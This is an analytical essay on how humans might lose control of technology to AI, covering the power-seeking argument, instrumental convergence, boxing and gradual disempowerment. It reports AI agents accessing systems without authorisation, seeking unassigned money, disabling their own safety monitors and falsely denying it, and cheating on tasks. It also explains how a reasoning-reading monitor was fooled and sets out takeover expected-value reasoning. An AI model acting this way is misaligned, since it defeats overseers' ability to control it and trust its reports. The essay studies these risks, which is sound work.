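The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". This definition excludes an AI that faithfully serves a dictator, however bad the results, because that AI is under someone's control.

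Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, compared definitions of loss of control and found that they vary a good deal. Some require only that people lose reliable direction or oversight of a system, while others require that people have no clear way to get it back. If an AI agent escaped from its developer's computers and engineers shut it down the next day, the escape would meet only the looser definition. Apollo proposes three grades instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

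People could lose control suddenly, for example if an AI seized weapons or vital computer systems, or slowly, as they left more decisions to machines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual loss as more likely, with AI models gaining influence across society, the economy and decision-making. The speed of the loss doesn't show whether an AI took control or people gave it up, since an AI with its own goals might gather power over many years and a government could hand an army to a machine in a day.

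A slow loss of control is easier to overlook than a sudden one. If the share of important decisions that people could still reverse fell by 10% a year, it would halve in under seven years, though no single year would look decisive.

### Advisers, infants and gorillas

The more intelligent party is often not the one in charge, though Turing moved quickly from greater intelligence to control. A president may have economists, generals and scientists who know far more about their subjects, but can still dismiss any of them. A less capable person can evidently stay in charge by controlling appointments, money and force, and by having one adviser check another.

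The comparison fails because advisers are human. A ruler has a fair idea of what they want, and they can't think a thousand times faster than the ruler or copy themselves. Advisers have also sometimes taken over, as Pepin did, though he had an army as well as intelligence.

In 2025 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested the bond between mother and baby as a model for living with superintelligent AI. The bond supports the idea that a more intelligent being can serve a weaker one if it cares enough. But evolution made parents care, and nobody has an equally reliable way to make an AI care about people. A baby also controls very little. It can summon a parent at night, but it can't refuse a vaccination or decide where the family lives.

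Gorillas are much stronger than people, but, as Bostrom observed, their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. People gained this power mostly without hostility, by clearing forests for their own purposes. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand because people decided to protect them, but the recovery has given them no more control over their fate.

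However, gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans would learn or keep a switch to turn them off. Human dominance also rests on numbers, language and knowledge built up over generations, and one unarmed person would not control a gorilla. The analogy supports the claim that a large gap in collective ability can decide who controls whom when the weaker side has not prepared, but people who build AI have a chance to prepare.

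The International AI Safety Report likewise treats capability as only one of three conditions for losing control. An AI would also need a tendency to use its abilities in ways that undermine human control, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity.

### Rule by a few people through AI

A perfectly obedient AI would leave humans in control, but perhaps only a few of them. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that did this work and always obeyed would remove this check. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Better alignment would therefore make control by machines less likely, but it could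 make rule by a few people easier.

James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of superintelligence hides this kind of power. He calls such talk an "apparatus of power" that presents the heads of AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from corporate accountability, job losses and biased software. One of his examples is the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements depend on algorithmic surveillance. Managers decide what the software is for, so this control doesn't require the software to have goals of its own.

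O'Sullivan is right that a warning can benefit the people who give it, but that doesn't make it false, and Turing gave his without an AI company to promote. O'Sullivan also says that the guardian role requires minimal regulation, but one of his examples, a 2023 American executive order, placed its strongest requirements on the developers of the largest models.

More recent events fit his account better. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

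Governments and companies also compete for control over AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how Anthropic insisted that the US Defense Department not use its model Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". This dispute was about which people should decide how AI is used, not about whether people or machines should decide.

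The White House sided with the government in its memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable military AI, or materially change it without official approval. An elected government has good reason not to want a private company to be able to disable its weapons. But the rule also removes a party that might have refused an abusive order. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for the use of AI.

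### What officials mean by human control

Xi Jinping told Trump in September 2026 that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The ministry's account does not specify which humans or what kind of control. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results of the visit, but no commitment to human control.

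Xi used almost the same words when he met Trump again in Shenzhen in November, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then described a narrower agreement about war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The first would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might leave that choice to the drone once a person had started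 the operation.

The word "involved" also sets no minimum for human involvement, so the officer who has 29 seconds per target would satisfy either version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

American policy on autonomous weapons uses yet another word, "judgment". The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A commander can exercise judgment in launching a weapon without being able to call it back. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive.

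The September accord is different because its controls are safeguards and audits within companies. Both governments could keep all the narrower promises, and people could still lose their influence over the general direction of technology.

### Five tests for a non-human mind

If control of technology passed to another mind, whether that mind counted as non-human would depend on what makes a mind human. The criterion could be what the mind is made of, where it came from, how it thinks, what it wants or what legal rights it has.

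| Case | Material | Descent | Psychology | Values | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically enhanced child | Human | Human | Human, unless the changes are extreme | Probably human | Full person |
| Person with an implant | Human, plus electronics | Human | Human | Human | Full person |
| Emulation | Computer | Copy of a human | Human, if the copy is accurate | Human at first | None yet |
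| Corporation | People, documents and machines | Human founders | No single human psychology | Depend on owners, laws and markets | Legal person with limited rights |
| AI trained on human writing | Computer | Human builders and texts | Human in some respects | Depend on training | None |

Judging whether a mind is human by its material gives strange results. The Stanford mice that carried human brain tissue were partly human by this test, though hardly anyone would call them human. Suppose also that surgeons replaced a person's 86 billion neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. By the material test, the person must stop being human at some point, but no single neuron seems important enough to make the difference. By the other tests, the mind might not have changed at all.

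If being human is defined by psychology, an accurate emulation of a human brain would count as human, but an extremely enhanced child might not. Someone with every helpful genetic variant would have human parents, human cells and full legal rights, but might think in ways that nobody alive could follow.

Values are a poor test of whether a mind is human because humans' values differ so much. A dictator is as human as the people he imprisons, yet an AI might share their values more closely than he does. But a mind's values are a better guide than its material to what it would do with control.

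A corporation has more legal standing than an emulation would, even though the emulation would be much more like a person. A parliament could reverse this by passing a law, without changing either of them. If corporations count as non-human minds, some control passed to them long ago. The East India Company had its own army and governed much of India, but people carried out all its decisions and could refuse. A company staffed entirely by AI systems would keep its legal rights but lose that human check.

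The clearest difference between an emulation and an AI is descent. A human-derived mind begins as a human or a copy of one, whereas an AI only learns from what humans wrote. This difference may blur if, as Schons expects, the first human emulation combines data from many people instead of copying one. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", treating them as descendants too.

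Descent is still the easiest test to apply, since it depends on how a mind began, which no later change can alter. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what the mind will become. An emulation that spent a thousand subjective years rewriting its goals would still be human by descent, even if it ended up with less in common with living people than an AI trained on their writing.

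## The argument that AI with its own goals would take control

According to a widely discussed argument, an AI would take control of technology from people if they stood in the way of its goals and it was capable enough to overcome them. It would not need to hate people or feel anything. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems and switched off software that monitored them. Investigators have mostly found AIs acting recklessly to complete a task, and have found no clear case of an AI seeking power for its own purposes.

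The argument has five premises:

1. AI will plan better than people, as Good assumed in 1965.
2. Some AI systems will pursue long-range goals. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), from a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues for this at length.
3. Those goals will differ from what people want. The philosophical basis is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).
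4. Most such goals will give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Stephen Omohundro argued for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a theorem that supports it.
5. People who resist will fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

The conclusion depends on all five. An AI that planned very well but stopped at the end of each task would not take control, and one that had the same goals as people would have little reason to.

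### Planning outside a board game

MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human level. For example, it cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human in three days. MIRI also cites the advantages of digital hardware, and says human brains could not easily grow larger because the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head.

Go has fixed rules, though, and a program can play itself millions of times, but nobody can replay an election or a war. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits forecasting too much for extra intelligence to help.

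AI's ability to persuade people looks like a greater risk. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 received basic personal facts about the people it debated online. When one side was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 64% of the time. Changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to hand over a password, but GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

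The premise is therefore better supported for work with quick feedback, such as programming, than for plans that take years and depend on other people's decisions. It is also harder to meet than it seems, because a system with its own goals would have to out-plan people who were using other AI systems to plan and to check it.

### Can AI remain a set of tools?

In this argument, an AI has a goal if it keeps steering towards some outcome when obstacles appear. A chess engine, for example, steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. MIRI expects more general systems to become just as persistent, because customers want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, which a system that gave up easily could not do.

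Other researchers have suggested building only tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that people could get everything they want from superintelligent AI through many specialised services. Each would have a limited task, budget and time, and none would need plans for the world.

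Vinge had already rejected the word "tool" in 1993. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This comparison assumes that the machine has purposes of its own, which Karnofsky and Drexler deny. The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a better reply in 2016. He argued that a tool that waits for a person to approve every step is slower than an agent that acts on its own, so buyers will tend to choose the agent. Buyers have since done so, and companies now let agents work alone for hours or days.

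Even so, most of these agents have goals that end. An agent that repairs a program works on it for a day and then stops. The second premise requires someone to build systems whose goals outlast a task, such as an AI that runs a business for years. That seems likely, since such a system would be valuable and only some developers have to build it. Drexler's design is a safer way to build AI, but it wouldn't stop other people from building something else.

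### Orthogonality

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The Legg-Hutter score similarly separates intelligence from goals, because it measures how much reward an agent earns, regardless of what earns the reward.

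Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could work out what morality requires without being moved to act on it, just as a historian can understand the Aztec religion without following it. This seems right about what is possible, and it is consistent with human experience, since very clever people have pursued terrible aims.

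But the orthogonality thesis doesn't establish which goals are likely. Developers train models on human writing and then reward behaviour they like, so a model's goals come from the same process as its abilities and aren't picked at random from all possible goals. The thesis implies that good goals won't appear automatically as AI gets more intelligent, but the third premise also requires that training fail to produce them.

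### Does training produce acceptable goals?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks attempts to align AI will fail, and divides the problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty, because developers reward behaviour and can't directly check which goal produced it.

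The argument's main analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with this, such as sweet and fatty food. Once they could manufacture such food, they ate far more than was good for them. Similarly, an AI might acquire a goal that matches its developers' intentions during training but departs from them when it has new options. MIRI adds that most possible goals for a superintelligence would be very bad for people, so not knowing its goal is no reason to expect a good one.

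Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Evolution could act on brains only indirectly, by selecting genes. Training adjusts every connection in a model directly, and developers can inspect the result. They expect this to give people far more influence over an AI's goals than evolution had over human goals.

Current models behave better than MIRI's analogy suggests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judges most of them "pretty well aligned". He thought it a close call whether he would rather trust the considered values of an older model, Claude 3 Opus, or those of an average human. He is still very worried about later models, partly because people will have to train them on work that humans can't check.

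Good behaviour is also weak evidence about a system that has never had a chance to take over. MIRI compares relying on it to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models harmful behaviour that appeared only under certain conditions, and ordinary safety training failed to remove it. The experiment did not show that such behaviour would arise by accident.

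In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, Rohan Subramani (2026) gives about a 90% chance that current models try to do what developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, so the chance that both hold is about 72%. Even if both hold, he believes that misalignment could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, because of the rare exceptions. A model that handled a billion requests a day and misbehaved on one in a million would misbehave a thousand times a day.

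Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he thought most of the risk came from systems that consistently had large unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether human slaves would also pass Subramani's first test. A slave may do what the master intends nearly all the time and still want to be free, so even a very high rate of obedience does not settle whether the third premise is true.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

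Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because the reasons come from how useful these actions are for achieving other goals, not from a love of power. A system whose goal is to win at chess, for instance, will win fewer games if someone switches it off or changes its goal to playing draughts, so it has a reason to resist both.

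In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues turned part of this into mathematics. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among $n$ others. Give each outcome a random value, with no bias towards any of them. Every outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so

$$P(\text{staying on is best})=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

If an agent can reach three outcomes by staying on and only one by shutting down, staying on is best for 75% of the ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes. With 99 outcomes available by staying on, the figure is 99%. The theorem extends this idea to longer sequences of choices. Roughly, if one action keeps open copies of all the options that another does, plus others, the first action is best for most ways of assigning rewards.

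The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what every action will do and always chooses the best one. It also assumes that goals can be treated as if they were shuffled at random, but developers don't choose goals that way. If they reward a model for accepting shutdown, the 75% figure no longer applies. "Power" in the theorem means having options, so keeping money in the bank counts as seeking power. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement that the agent always choose the best action, but Turner has since warned against using the original theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

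The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more limited result in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also gave an imaginary agent random desires and asked which choices it would tend to make. The agent tended to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open. Gallow found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that instrumental convergence only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. An agent that prefers to keep its choices open would still have some reason to resist shutdown if shutdown removed all its later choices.

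Thorstad objects that even a real tendency to seek power may be limited. An AI could want more computing time without wanting to disempower humanity, just as most companies want more money but don't try to overthrow the government. Defenders can answer that companies hold back because they would probably lose, while a superintelligence might win.

Suppose an AI would achieve a share $c$ of its goal by cooperating with people, all of it by successfully taking control, and none of it if it tried and failed. Trying to take control is then worthwhile only if the chance of success $p$ is greater than $c$. If cooperation would achieve 60% of the goal, the AI should attempt a takeover only if it expects a better than 60% chance of success. People could therefore make an attempt less attractive by giving AI systems goals that cooperation largely satisfies, or by making success less likely. The fourth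 premise is strongest for an AI that has an open-ended goal and little to gain from cooperating, and much weaker for one with a short, modest task.

### Keeping a faster mind locked up

Good saw that control could be a problem. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would be relying on the machine's advice before they knew whether they could trust it.

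By the time Vinge wrote in 1993, Drexler had proposed another solution, which was to confine a superhuman machine and examine its results before using them. Vinge thought this could not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. Like Bostrom's fast emulation, they would have about a thousand years to plan during one of their masters' working days.

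However fast a confined AI could think, it would still need a way out. It has at least one, since its owners want to read its answers, and those answers could mislead or persuade them. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI in text conversations, and both times the person acting as guard agreed to let him out. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the guards.

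MIRI objects that an AI buried underground with no connection to the world would be safe but useless. People build AI to use it, so they give it access. Vinge expected the same pressure to defeat rules built into the machine. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. This is too strong as a general claim, because some safety measures make a machine more useful, as good brakes do for a car. It is more plausible when the rule forbids something profitable.

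### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally to the fifth premise. They argue that writers on superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Humans became powerful through technology and institutions more than through cleverer brains. An AI's power depends on the accounts, money, machines and legal authority that people let it have, so society can limit its power without limiting its intelligence.

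This is part of their broader view of AI as a "normal technology". They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. Meanwhile, people can use familiar safeguards that don't require solving alignment first, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that intelligence is a way of getting power. A system with no money could earn or steal some, then pay people to do things it couldn't do itself. They don't think anyone needs to know its exact plan to predict that it would win, just as a beginner playing a strong chess engine can predict who will win without being able to predict its moves. The analogy is weaker because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all of them.

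Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find experts divided over how powerful AI will become and whether its builders will keep control of it. Some expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming military power, through cyberattacks, drone swarms or defences against nuclear missiles, and to keep control of the AI. Others expect the AI to be just as powerful but think its builders will lose control. A third group doubts that AI will bring such decisive weapons. If this group is right, people could successfully resist even a superintelligence, because their armies and governments would be comparable to it in strength.

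Humans could also use well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others, and these might catch problems that people would miss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers it unsound to rely on unaligned systems to align more powerful ones, since the monitoring systems might have the same faults as the systems they monitor.

Whether the fifth premise holds seems to depend on how much access AI has when a conflict begins. A single system without resources would probably lose to a prepared society, but one that already ran factories, payments and armies would not need to seize them. People may grant that access step by step without any conflict.

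### What AI agents did in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic at first described the incidents as more like operational failures, but its fuller assessment, published in September, found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to do harm to finish the task.

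The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to conceal anything or evade oversight. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it usually carried on when researchers re-ran the same situation. These incidents show recklessness in a task rather than a wish for power. But in the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 went looking for money to buy something it needed for the exercise. This gives some support to Omohundro's argument, since even a narrow task led the model to seek resources nobody had given it.

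In a simulated version of one such exercise, two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of trials, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to real situations. The assessment also leaves out another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during British government tests, after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

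The incidents also show that monitoring, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards, can work, but not if the monitor trusts the system's own account. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real.

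OpenAI's disclosures are harder to interpret. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. In one, an agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it applied far too widely an earlier instruction about not sending messages. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

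OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, and had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off. Excessive obedience explains the first case fairly well, but not the false denial, which could be an error or a lie. So the cases show at least recklessness, and it's unclear whether there was anything worse.

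The summer's events at OpenAI come closest to what the argument predicts. In July its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, in what OpenAI called the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective that shares the title of their book, describes groups of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated "their own mortality". Some agents sacrificed themselves for others. Omohundro expected agents to gather resources, and cooperation makes such behaviour more dangerous. But if the agents wanted resources mainly to do well on their tasks, they sought power as a means, which is not evidence of a lasting wish to rule. Self-sacrifice also fits a shared aim better than a simple drive to survive.

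Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report. It addresses how much anyone knows about the models' alignment. It reports no new misbehaviour, so it is not evidence of recklessness or a wish for power.

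In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had likewise judged the risk from an earlier model very low but not negligible. Reassurance based on models' limited ability will not last if that ability keeps growing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to seize control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but a model may have learned to do well on them without becoming safer.

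### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds. He split it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
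|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them merely attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
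| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The last step is about whether the outcome would be terrible, so Carlsmith's figure for a permanent loss of control is the 5.4% in the row above. In 2022 he revised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two steps have arguably come true since then. Companies are building systems that plan and outperform most experts at hacking and mathematics, and they have strong incentives to continue. If both steps are certain and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of losing control is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10%. Anyone who thinks current models fall short of Carlsmith's description would give a lower estimate.

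Yudkowsky objects to this kind of multiplication, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely, because people rarely give a step more than 80% or 90%, and they forget other routes to the same result. They also fail to update. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a 60% chance, because they can't decide between a pessimist who says 90% for every step and an optimist who says 30%. Multiplying 60% by itself six times gives under 5%. But if there is an even chance that either adviser is right about everything, the true figure is

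$$\frac{0.9^6+0.3^6}{2}\approx 27\%$$

The difference arises because each step that comes true is evidence that the pessimist is right. Once the first step happens, the probability of the second should rise from 60% to 75%. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each of his estimates assumes the earlier steps, but it's hard to raise the later numbers by the right amount. It's also common to make the opposite mistake and find a takeover story more convincing with every step added, although each extra step can only make the whole story less probable.

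Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which varied widely. Soares put it above 77% and Thorstad at 0.00002%, almost four million times lower.

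## The argument that people would hand over control step by step

People could lose control of technology even if no AI tried to take it. According to this argument, companies and governments will give AI more and more of their work because it is faster or cheaper than people, and those that refuse will fall behind. Each step may be reasonable, but together they could leave people unable to change course, even if every system does what its owner asks.

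Workers' share of American income reached a record low in 2026, which fits the argument. But the decline began in 2001, long before AI could do much paid work, and income figures don't show who makes decisions.

### Butler's letter and Vinge's race

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. He thought people were bringing this about by making machines better at regulating themselves and by spending more of their lives tending them. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people kindly, he thought, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already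 enslaved.

His reassurance holds only while the machines need human help, as he partly admitted when discussing machines that might one day reproduce. Horses are a discouraging precedent, since the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work (Mohseni 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*).

Vinge argued that people might not stop in time because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. This is too strong, since governments did agree to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But nearly every country joined that agreement, and industry found substitutes. Vinge's claim is more convincing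 where rivals can ignore a ban and no substitute works as well.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. If AI removed that need, people would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, since much of that steering depends on money and on the ability to withhold work.

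Most people have money to spend because someone pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to serve people who live on them. In the milder outcome, people grow richer through investments or state benefits but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

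Culture has depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, which did little harm, of culture spreading partly through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality known as "Sydney". Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then imitate it with little prompting.

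States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers have had a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would be in a similar position. Vinge quoted Eric Drexler's suggestion that governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". But Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, remained a democracy, so a state can keep serving people it no longer needs for revenue.

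The links between these institutions can speed up a loss of control or reverse it. As a correction, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend more on the government while it depended less on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, though voters and courts eventually restricted tobacco. Whether a loss of control speeds up or reverses probably depends on how much influence people still have when they notice the problem.

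### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also determine which AI systems survive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI meets all three conditions, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

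Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI can also make money in illegal ways, so its company may earn more and attract imitators. A system that people find hard to switch off, perhaps because it runs a power grid, would also tend to stay in use. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

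However, developers and customers do much of the selecting, and they could favour obedience, as dog breeders have. Mohseni calculates when penalties would stop badly behaved systems from spreading. Suppose that well-behaved systems leave 20% of resources to people and badly behaved ones keep everything. If monitors catch half of the badly behaved systems and take 30% of their resources, a badly behaved system loses 15% on average. That is less than the 20% it gains by misbehaving, so these systems spread. If the monitors take 50%, the average loss is 25% and the badly behaved systems die out.

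But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, and the badly behaved ones don't report each other, even the 50% penalty works only while fewer than a fifth of the systems are badly behaved. Above that level, there are too few honest monitors. The calculation assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more resources. This seems reasonable for an AI that runs a business and reinvests the profits, but less so for one whose developer decides how many copies to run.

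### One reviewer and 5,000 decisions

Suppose an insurance firm lets AI decide claims and employs one reviewer, who has the right to overturn any decision. She can examine 50 decisions a day, chosen at random. The AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and she recognises every error she sees.

| Decisions a day | Share she can examine | Wrong decisions a day | Wrong decisions she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
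| 50 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 500 | 10% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 49.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 499.5 |

As the firm grows from 50 decisions a day to 5,000, she keeps her formal right to decide but loses effective control of 99% of the decisions, because she never sees them.

She still has some control over the system as a whole. If the share of wrong decisions rose from 1% to 5%, she would find two or three a day instead of one every two days. She would probably notice within a week or two and could ask the firm to stop the AI. Random checks are much worse at catching rare disasters. A mistake that happened once in 100,000 decisions would occur every 20 days, but she would find one only about every five and a half years. The AI could instead send her the decisions it rated most likely to be wrong, but then she would depend on those ratings being accurate.

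Suppose a rival employs no reviewer. If the AI costs 10 cents per decision and the reviewer costs $400 a day, the firm spends $900 a day and the rival $500. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, the slowest rate that Genewein and colleagues expect, the AI would cost $31 a day after two years. The firm would then spend $431 a day, about 14 times as much as its rival. The gap would still be only $400 a day, which a large insurer could easily afford. Checking every claim would take 100 reviewers and cost $40,000 a day, and customers would have to wait for their answers. A firm that did this would struggle if customers chose mainly by price and speed.

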